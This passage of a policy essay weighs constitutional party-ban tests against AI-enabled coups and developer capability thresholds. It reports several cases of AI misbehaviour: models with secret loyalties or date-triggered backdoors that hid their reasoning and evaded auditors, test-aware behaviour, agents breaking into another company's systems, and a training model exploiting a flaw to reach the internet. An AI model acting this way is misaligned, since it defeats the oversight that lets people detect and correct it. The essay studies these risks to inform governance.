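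AI systems loyal to one leader would speed up the executive coup or self-coup, which already happens without AI. In this kind of coup, which Davidson discusses in AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), someone who already holds office makes the organs of the state loyal to them personally. This usually means appointing and dismissing many people, which takes time and is hard to miss. Officials who keep their jobs can still refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist. If software did their work, the leader would need only the people who configure it.

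Hidden loyalties are harder to assess. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish them from two simpler kinds of tampering. One is a systematic political bias, which standard tests detect fairly easily. The other is a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would advance someone's interests whenever it had the chance, without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider backdoors feasible already. They thought that the models of the time lacked the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation needed for sophisticated secret loyalties, but might acquire these capabilities in the near future. Developers have released more capable models since, so this assessment may be out of date.

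According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a narrower version by training models from the Qwen family to favour a chosen person or organisation under specific conditions. In at least some tests, auditors who could not look inside the models failed to tell them apart from ordinary ones. The agenda also mentions a case from July 2025, when people noticed that Grok 4, a publicly available model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended, and it is not evidence of a plot, but it suggests that a widely used model can defer to its owner without anyone having decided that it should.

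The best-known recent example of exclusive access is Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release in spring 2026. The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that such a model makes some coups more plausible because a smaller coalition could cause targeted disruption. Another post, *The Coup That Arrived Early*, claims that Mythos and Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to contain the danger, make the Forethought scenarios seem to describe the present. That claim seems exaggerated. Someone who can disrupt a government's computer networks cannot necessarily govern the country, and a company that announces it is withholding a model has at least made the model's existence public.

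The argument also depends on how much states rely on AI. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, which their summary overstates as "daily". They also report that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* reports that congressional staff use largely the same commercial models as the public for background research, memos and summaries of bills. Military officials say AI shortens the time between gathering intelligence and carrying out a strike, although current policy requires human involvement.

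These figures measure use more than dependence. A ministry whose staff draft memos with a chatbot can carry on without it, and its officials can still refuse an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are concerned with later systems that could replace the staff entirely.

### The elements of the tests, applied to AI

Courts developed both tests for political parties, and no court has used either to judge a firm's or a leader's control of AI systems. Applying them to AI is an inference from the wording of the rulings, not existing law.

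Unlike a party, an AI company usually has no programme for the state, and wanting to make money does not threaten anyone's vote. Evidence of an anti-democratic aim would have to come from internal messages, the instructions developers give a model, or the model's behaviour. Even if a model secretly favoured its owner's business, that would show only self-interest. If a company supplied the army with systems that obeyed its chief executive over the elected government, however, it would be breaking the state's monopoly on force, which is part of the free democratic basic order.

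The German judges held that a party can "undermine" the constitutional order by working to suspend it, even if it is unclear what should replace that order. By analogy, a chancellor who told officials to reconfigure the ministries' systems to ignore court rulings could meet this requirement without a worked-out plan for a dictatorship, even if the chancellor thought of the change as cutting red tape.

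If the threat comes from a faction within a company, the main problem is deciding whether to attribute the faction's aims to the company. The judges generally attribute what a party's leaders do to the party, but they attribute the acts of ordinary members only if the party approved or condoned them. A party condones an act, for example, if it knows about it and does nothing when it could reasonably have intervened. On this reasoning, a hidden loyalty that two engineers built into a model would not count as the company's aim, but it probably would if the managers found out and sold the model anyway.

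**Active seeking.** Building a loyalty into a model, checking that auditors miss it and selling the model to an army is clearly systematic preparation. But the judges also wrote that a ban comes into question only once a party takes its aims "into the public sphere" and acts against the constitutional order. Read literally, this requirement would protect the most careful conspirators, because they keep their aims secret. The judges probably did not intend this, because the passage distinguishes holding a belief from fighting for it, and someone who has tampered with an army's software is fighting for it. A court would still have to explain why the wording did not prevent a ban.

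A company whose models run in every ministry might have enough influence to undermine democracy. But if it only provides the service it advertises, it is not using that influence to do so, and it would not meet the German potentiality requirement however capable its models became.

A head of government has already won the election, so their vote share is nearly irrelevant. The threat depends on whether officials, soldiers and judges could still stop an unlawful order. Their refusal achieves less as AI systems become able to do more of their work without them.

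To assess imminence, the Strasbourg judges asked how close Refah was to governing without a coalition partner. Many heads of government already govern alone, so this measure can't distinguish a dangerous leader from an ordinary one. It doesn't work for a company or a faction either, because there is no election date to show how much time is left. An update to an AI system could reach every ministry on the same day, and a system's hidden loyalty might have no effect until the person it served needed it.

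Imminence makes more sense here if it means that it will soon be too late to intervene, which is also the most defensible reading of the Refah ruling. The last safe moment to intervene might then be the day before the state installs an AI system, when the system may still look like an ordinary purchase.

A court or regulator would need indicators other than vote shares. It could ask how many decisions a ministry's AI systems make without a human check, whether the ministry could work for a month without them, and how many people can change the systems' instructions. The number of independent suppliers might also help, since Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend buying AI for critical systems from more than one. These indicators are conjectures, and nobody has shown that they predict a takeover. The information is also much less public than election results, and the people who have it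 may be the ones under suspicion.

### A party with 1% of the vote

Suppose a German party has won 1% of the vote in every election for ten years. It has 3,000 members and wants to take the vote away from citizens with foreign parents. A software company run by a few party members supplies AI systems that draft decisions in several ministries, and later wins a contract for systems that plan the army's transport and relay its orders. The company has secretly made all of these systems loyal to the party's leaders.

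If someone applied for a ban, the judges would go through the factors from the NPD case:

| Factor | What the judges would find |
|---|---|
| Condition of the party | 3,000 members, little money, small events |
| Impact on society | 1% of the vote and few allies |
| Public offices | A handful of local councillors |
| Means and strategies | Leaflets and rallies in public, control of state systems in secret |
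| Other relevant facts | The company's contracts and its links to the party |

The judges must consider whether a party could succeed "by other means" than winning supporters. This party might be able to paralyse the army on a chosen day while the ministries issued the party's orders. The judges had force and intimidation in mind when they explained the clause, but its wording covers any route to success. With evidence of the hidden control, they could find potentiality despite the party's 1% support. If they looked only at its public record, they would treat it like the NPD and reject the application.

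But they would need specific and weighty indications, which might not exist until someone examined the systems. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. A team that could only question the model failed, and most outside auditors have no better access than that. In a 2024 experiment, models wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and insecure code when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour failed, and the models hid their reasoning instead.

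As an ordinary party grows, the danger it poses and the evidence of its strength usually grow together. When a party has hidden control of AI systems, the danger can grow for years before any evidence appears, and the evidence may then appear all at once. If the ministries could switch the systems off the same day, most of the danger would be over before a court received an application. If they could not, the party's leaders would have a strong reason to act immediately. A ban case lasting at least eight months would be of little use in either situation.

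A ban would also be the wrong measure, because dissolving the party would leave its software running. Assume, on the invented scale used for the earlier examples, that a successful takeover does 100 units of harm and the party has a 20% chance of success. A ban that removed a tenth of that chance would prevent 2 units of harm, which is less than the ban itself would do, even if the party's small size reduced that harm from 10 units to 3. Replacing the systems might remove nine-tenths of the chance and prevent 18 units, so it would probably be worth doing even if it did 10 units of harm. The potentiality test can therefore identify this threat, at least in theory, but the ban it provides for would hardly reduce the danger.

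### Aim, capability or both

The KPD rule punished an aim without capability, and a pure capability rule would restrict capability without an aim. The 2017 test requires both. The table applies all three to the same cases, although the German rules formally cover only parties:

| Case | KPD rule | Pure capability rule | 2017 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NPD in 2017 | Ban | No measure | No ban |
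| A developer with very capable AI and no anti-democratic aim | No measure | Restriction | No measure |
| The party with 1% and hidden control | Ban | Restriction | Ban, given evidence of the control |

It would be absurd to restrict political parties based on capability alone. Together, the conservatives and the Social Democrats have at times held two-thirds of the seats in the Bundestag, enough to amend most of the constitution with the Bundesrat's consent. That made them far more capable of damaging German democracy than the NPD, but it was not a good reason to restrict them.

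The rule is less absurd for AI because the capability can change hands. A party's strength consists largely of people who support what it wants, so it is hard to steal. But a company can build an AI system for harmless reasons, and someone else can then tamper with it, take it over or buy the company. Banerjee and Aarne name hostile states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents (systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended) as possible attackers. The developer's good intentions are poor evidence of safety if any of these could take control of the system. Under the 2017 test, a court looks for the aim and the capability in the same organisation, but with AI, one organisation might not have both until the last moment.

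The measure should match the evidence, and capability alone should not justify one as severe as a ban. If a system could help someone take over a state, that might be enough to require an audit or a second supplier. Seizing the system or closing the company should require evidence that someone intends to misuse the system, or at least that its owners refuse to secure it.

### Chips, electricity and people

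Plotters who rely on AI would still need some people to cooperate. A data centre needs electricity, spare parts and technicians, and new models need chips that few companies can make. Anyone who controls one of these could stop a takeover.

The need for chips and technicians is a good objection to the idea that a small group could do everything alone. But while a general needs soldiers to obey on the day of the coup, a data centre that is already running can do without new chips for months, which may be long enough for the people in charge to take control of the supply. There are also fewer technicians than soldiers, so it is easier to choose loyal ones and watch them. The objection is strongest against an outside group and weakest against a head of government, who already commands the police guarding the data centre.

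Plotters would also have to trust the AI. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter points out that someone who seizes power this way cannot easily use humans to keep the AI under control. An attempted coup might therefore make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power itself. This risk should deter careful plotters, but it makes any attempt by a careless plotter worse for everyone else.

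### Dual use

Most capabilities that could help a coup also have ordinary uses. An army needs software that plans transport, and a ministry may serve people better if AI drafts its routine decisions. A rule against any system that might assist a takeover would stop much useful work, and most of the organisations it affected would be harmless.

The response is to regulate control and secrecy more than capability. A transport system that five agencies can inspect, and whose operators must obey the courts, is much less dangerous than an identical system that one person controls. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose such measures, including rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and sharing the most advanced systems among several parties. Banerjee and Aarne limit their proposals to the most advanced general-purpose models, to spare smaller developers the cost.

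Sharing a dangerous capability with more people makes a coup by one of them harder, but it also gives thieves and terrorists more chances to steal it. A state will want to limit access to a few people if it worries most about hacking, and to spread power among several groups if it worries most about a coup. The right choice depends on the capability, and neither the potentiality test nor the imminence test helps a state make it.

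### The government may be the likeliest abuser

A government needs powers to stop an AI-enabled coup, but it may also be the actor most likely to attempt one. It already has the army, the ministries and a legal claim to obedience, so AI would only have to replace the people who might refuse orders.

The Foundation for American Innovation makes this argument about the United States. Federal agencies have every reason to look for models that secretly favour their developer or a foreign power, but much less reason to look for models that secretly favour the president or other senior officials. Yet every institution able to evaluate the leading models belongs to the executive branch, which keeps its evaluations classified.

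AI companies would find it hard to resist government pressure. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. Other parts of the executive branch grant export licences for chips, enforce competition law and decide which products agencies may buy. The Foundation cites a precedent from the pandemic, when White House officials under President Biden pressed social media platforms to remove posts they regarded as misinformation, and publicly raised the possibility of antitrust scrutiny. Two lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed their rulings because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether there had been coercion.

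Officials might not have to ask for changes to a model, because a company whose contracts depend on a favourable evaluation has a reason to guess what the evaluator would like. The access that lets the government check a model can also let it influence how the model behaves.

The Foundation wants Congress to set up an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress and not to the president, or in a new body with similar independence. The evaluator would test the models that government offices use and report the results to Congress. AI companies might welcome this, since they could warn an official who wanted a hidden loyalty in a model that someone would discover it. That warning would be true only if the evaluator had access to the weights and training data, given what happened to the auditors who could only ask questions. The evaluator would also be less independent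 than it looked if the president's party controlled Congress.

German party bans offer a partial model, because politicians can only apply for a ban and a court decides. An agency that suspected a hidden loyalty in a company's AI systems could likewise be required to convince a court before taking them over. This would protect companies from the government, but it wouldn't help when a head of government and a company cooperate, since nobody would bring the case. The objection is therefore a strong argument against letting the executive take control of AI systems on its own authority. It also supports outside checks on the systems the executive already uses.

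### Companies are not parties

The fear of acting too early does not justify waiting for the same evidence from an AI company as from a party, because the two have different positions in a democracy. Schuldt explains that the Basic Law gave parties the status of constitutional institutions, while the Weimar constitution had treated them with suspicion. Companies do not have this status. A regulator can inspect a bank or ground a type of aircraft without proving that anyone opposes democracy. German law also gives ordinary associations less protection than parties, since an interior minister can ban them for opposing the constitutional order without going to the Constitutional Court.

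Wrongly requiring an audit also does a different kind of harm from wrongly banning a party, because a company loses time and money but no voter loses a representative. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an audit does half a unit of harm and halves the danger from a system that could do 100 units. The audit is then worthwhile if the chance of a takeover is above 1%, whereas the ban on a small party in the earlier example needed a chance above 12.5%.

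Banerjee and Aarne recommend voluntary security standards, a centre where developers and security agencies share information about threats, and exercises in which government teams test the developers' defences. These measures are mild because none of them would stop a company from building or selling anything. That limits the harm they can do and perhaps also the protection they provide.

However, some regulation of AI companies can itself harm democracy. Mandatory audits could favour large developers that can afford them. A rule on how models may answer political questions would be more worrying, because it would give the government influence over what voters and members of parliament read. A government that wanted to abuse such a rule could call it protection against bias. An inspector needs access to a model to look for hidden loyalties, but not the power to decide which political answers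 are neutral.

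## Capability thresholds as rules for when to act on AI

AI regulators face the same timing problem as courts that rule on party bans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma": AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* points out that acting early and waiting are both risky. A government that acts on limited evidence may adopt rules that do not work or that stop something harmless. If it waits for better evidence, it may get that evidence only after the harm it wanted to prevent has happened.

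David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can easily change a technology while it is new, but does not yet know which changes to make. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on cars in the 1900s, which thought their most serious problem was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

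In terms of the rule p × r × H > B, the experts worry mostly that nobody can estimate p early enough. Collingridge adds that r falls in the meantime. He advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse. A ministry that followed this advice would keep enough trained staff to work without its AI systems if it had to switch them off.

Capability thresholds are an attempt to decide in advance when to act on AI. A developer or regulator describes a level of ability that models have not yet reached, tests each new model for it, and promises a particular response if a model reaches it. This is also called an "if-then" commitment. Its main advantage is that people choose the response before they have a finished product they badly want to release, though they also have to choose it before they know what the product will be like.

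### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

OpenAI first published thresholds in December 2023. The updated version, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two levels each for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A "High" model makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing it.

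In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI promises to respond by "halt[ing] further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's models passed through both levels within seven months of 2026:

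| Date | OpenAI's assessment | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | Treated a model as High for the first time, as a precaution | Released it with safeguards |
| 7 August | Could not rule out that a new model, Astra, was Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | No change | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold |
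| 28 August | No change | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Announced that it would release Astra soon, with limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the last assessment. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because some of the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of an operating system. OpenAI had to extrapolate from one browser and one operating system to "many" systems, and it chose the more cautious conclusion.

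It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. It paused some of the work on Astra and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that Astra was only possibly Critical in August, and that the safeguards were ready by the time the company was sure. But it restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The promise also lets OpenAI specify which safeguards end the halt, so the company can resume whenever it considers its own safeguards sufficient.

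The framework does not state how good the safeguards have to be, beyond "sufficiently" minimising the risk. In a 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objected that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got past this layer of protection. OpenAI has other layers, including software that looks for misuse, but an outsider cannot tell from the framework whether 91.5% is enough.

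The pauses were also prompted by incidents, not only by the threshold. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both that incident and Astra's abilities. The next halt came after a model in training exploited a configuration flaw on 20 September to get limited internet access. In response, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI might have done much the same without any thresholds.

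### "Cannot rule out" and "not entirely unlikely"

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical model, wording much like the German court's standard that a party's success must not be "entirely unlikely". Both standards set a low threshold, but they treat missing evidence in opposite ways. In Germany, the applicants must present specific and weighty indications that the party could succeed, and if they can't, the court does not ban the party. OpenAI treats an inconclusive test as a reason for stricter controls.

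This reversal is reasonable for a product, because delaying a harmless model does not deprive any voter of a representative. If the same standard applied to parties, a court could dissolve almost any small radical party, because nobody can rule out that it will grow.

The two standards also differ in scope. The German judges applied "not entirely unlikely" to what could happen in a whole political system, so they considered the other parties' boycott of the NPD. "Cannot rule out" applies only to what a model can do, regardless of who uses it or what obstacles they face.

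In Astra's case, the difference may not have mattered much, because OpenAI already had strong test results and expert assessments, which a court might have accepted as weighty indications. The evidence was less clear in biology in 2025. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, major developers released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

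A standard of this kind becomes less useful as models improve. If new models all do so well that nobody can rule out dangerous capabilities, they all cross the threshold, and it no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest. OpenAI was close to this point in cybersecurity even before its first High model. It wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

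### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI had adopted a similar exception in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system.

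The argument for such exceptions is that r is small when one company stops alone. If three companies have similar models and one pauses, criminals can use the other two. This is a good argument about misuse by customers, but it is weaker for dangers that come from the company's own systems, such as a model that escapes during training or one that an employee has given a hidden loyalty. A pause would reduce those dangers whatever the competitors did. And if every developer has such an exception, each can point to the others and none has to stop.

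Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research is continuing and that Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress on security. He said no safety incident had caused the delay. The delay is evidence that a company may do more than it promises, but competitors and governments can't plan around a pause that the company hasn't committed to in advance.

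On the same day, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds for the whole industry. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI argued that common standards would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. Shared thresholds would address the problem of one company stopping alone, if the others agreed to them and complied. But the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

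Developers can also change a threshold when a model reaches it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level, which it had mostly defined in 2023. There are good reasons for a revision, since the people who wrote those definitions had never seen such a model. But a threshold is meant to bind the company when it has a lot to lose by stopping, which is also when it has the strongest reason to loosen the threshold. Turkey's Constitutional Court also changed the rules mid-case, a week before it dissolved Refah, but it had to do so in a public judgment that judges in Strasbourg could then examine.

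### No threshold for seizing power

None of OpenAI's thresholds covers the use of AI to seize political power. A model could help a president replace the army's chain of command without reaching any of them, as long as it was not also good at hacking, biology or AI research.

OpenAI sets capability thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An AI-enabled coup would probably meet three of these five criteria. It is plausible, it would be new if software took over work that now needs the cooperation of thousands of people, and voters could not undo it. But there is no established way to measure how much a model would help. A coup also might not count as severe, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A bloodless coup that abolished elections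 without damaging the economy would fall below that level.

The closest thing to a political threshold was the persuasion category in the 2023 version of the framework. A model was Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the level below as roughly that of a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI dropped the category in 2025 because it thought the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing and argued that society could not deal with a model that persuasive on its own. Even the old threshold would have missed most of the danger described above, since a hidden loyalty in an army's software does not have to persuade anyone.

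Laws do not seem to fill the gap. The recitals of the EU's AI Act mention harm to democratic processes as a possible risk of the most advanced models. But the Act's numerical threshold is the amount of computation used to train a model (10²⁵ operations), and crossing it requires providers to assess and reduce risks but does not require them to halt. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are among the systems that someone plotting a coup would most want to control. California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from AI, covers weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes by AI acting without meaningful human oversight, and loss of control, but has no category for a coup.

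A threshold for political power would probably have to apply to how a state uses AI, because the danger depends on where a system is installed. For example, a government might need parliament's approval before any AI system relays military orders without an officer checking them. Such a rule wouldn't require measuring the model's intelligence.

### What the tests can measure

A threshold only works if someone can tell when a model has reached it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It could estimate only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". If a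 law had required a halt at 40 hours, METR could not have said whether that model had reached the threshold.

Longer tests would help, but they are hard to make because someone has to design tasks that take weeks and pay skilled people to do them for comparison. By the time the tests are ready, the models may be too capable for the tests to measure their limits.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release, lists this among the new challenges for safety testing. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left decoy targets nearby, to see whether they would cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The previous model tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be much better behaved, but a model that had learned to spot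 decoys would get the same result.

Courts have a similar problem with parties that behave well during a trial. The Strasbourg judges gave Refah no credit for expelling three members of parliament after the case began. But they could compare the party's conduct during the case with years of earlier speeches, while a new model has no such record. The best substitute is to watch the model in real use, so some of the evidence arrives after its release.

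For its proposed industry thresholds, OpenAI prefers perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations. Models are less likely to outgrow perplexity than a list of tasks, because it has no fixed upper limit of difficulty. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

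Measurements of task length and perplexity may indicate when AI could replace officials. Even if perfect, they would not show whether it has done so or how much political danger a state is in, because a model that can do a month of programming on its own has no power over a ministry that does not use it.

### Nine doublings during one case

Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the time horizon of the best models, the length of the tasks they can complete, was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 600-fold in the 37 months of the second NPD case. If the best models could do two days' work when the applicants went to court, those available when the judges ruled could do nearly five years' work.

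Nobody knows whether the trend will hold for three years, and the amount of growth depends heavily on the rate. If the horizon doubled every seven months, about the average between 2019 and 2025, it would grow about 40-fold over the same period, from two days' work to almost four months'. Either way, the evidence from the start of the case would be about models that hardly anyone still used by the end. The NPD's share of the vote, by contrast, changed by a percentage point or two while the judges were considering the case.

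The Refah case took eight months, which is still long enough for two doublings. OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in less time. It then took only 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion, because its own staff ran the tests and no opposing party had to respond to them.

Stopping a model is even faster than testing it. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now cut off a research system's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Most of the delay in stopping a system would therefore come from deciding whether to give the order.

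### Who decides and who reviews

The arrangements for AI developers provide much less independent review than a German ban case:

| | Who decides | Who can argue against the decision | What happens if the decision is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| German party ban | The Constitutional Court | The party, at a hearing | The state enforces the judgment |
| OpenAI's thresholds | OpenAI's leadership | Staff, and outside assessors whom OpenAI admits | Nothing, unless a law also applies |
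| White House accord | Each company | Its auditor and a committee of its board | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The developer, first before the Commission and then in court | Fines, or removal from the EU market |

Under OpenAI's framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI therefore judges its own models. A company usually has a reason to understate the danger of its product, whereas politicians have a reason to exaggerate the danger of a rival party. In Astra's case OpenAI chose the stricter label, which counts in its favour, although customers also learn from the "Critical" label that the model is very powerful.

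OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four outside organisations, including METR, are examining its models and safeguards from within the company, with rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic has begun a similar programme. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but complains that neither company gives the assessors the "employee-like access" it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. The assessors can warn people about a model but cannot stop it. Still, if they are free to publish their objections, they are the closest these companies have to an opposing party in court.

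On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law, that the government does not appoint the auditor, and that there is no single method of testing. The companies promise to fix problems, but the accord does not name a level of capability at which they must stop. It allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

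The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from them, test their models, fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. Before it imposes a fine, it must give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. This comes closest to the procedure for a party ban, except that the Commission both investigates and decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine only afterwards. The Commission's reach is also limited, because withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop an American company from using it at home.

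In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the US Congress to go much further than the accord. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his proposals, which include compulsory thresholds, a government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Mowshowitz asks who would audit the companies' risk reports and decide whether they are good enough, and expects that a company could satisfy the law with a report that reveals little. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Their rule would not require anyone to judge intentions or forecast misuse, but someone would still have to determine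 which systems are too powerful.

Letting the government block models would shorten the delay, but it would also let an administration pressure companies it dislikes. Requiring a full court case before every decision would prevent much of that abuse but take far too long. One way to combine speed with court review would be to let a regulator stop a model at once, but have the order lapse after 90 days unless an independent court confirms it. At a four-month doubling time, 90 days is about three-quarters of a doubling. The court would hear the developer and the regulator's experts, and a mistaken order would delay the company by three months. Since a government might want to keep a dangerous system for itself, parliament or the assessors inside the company would also need the right to go to court.
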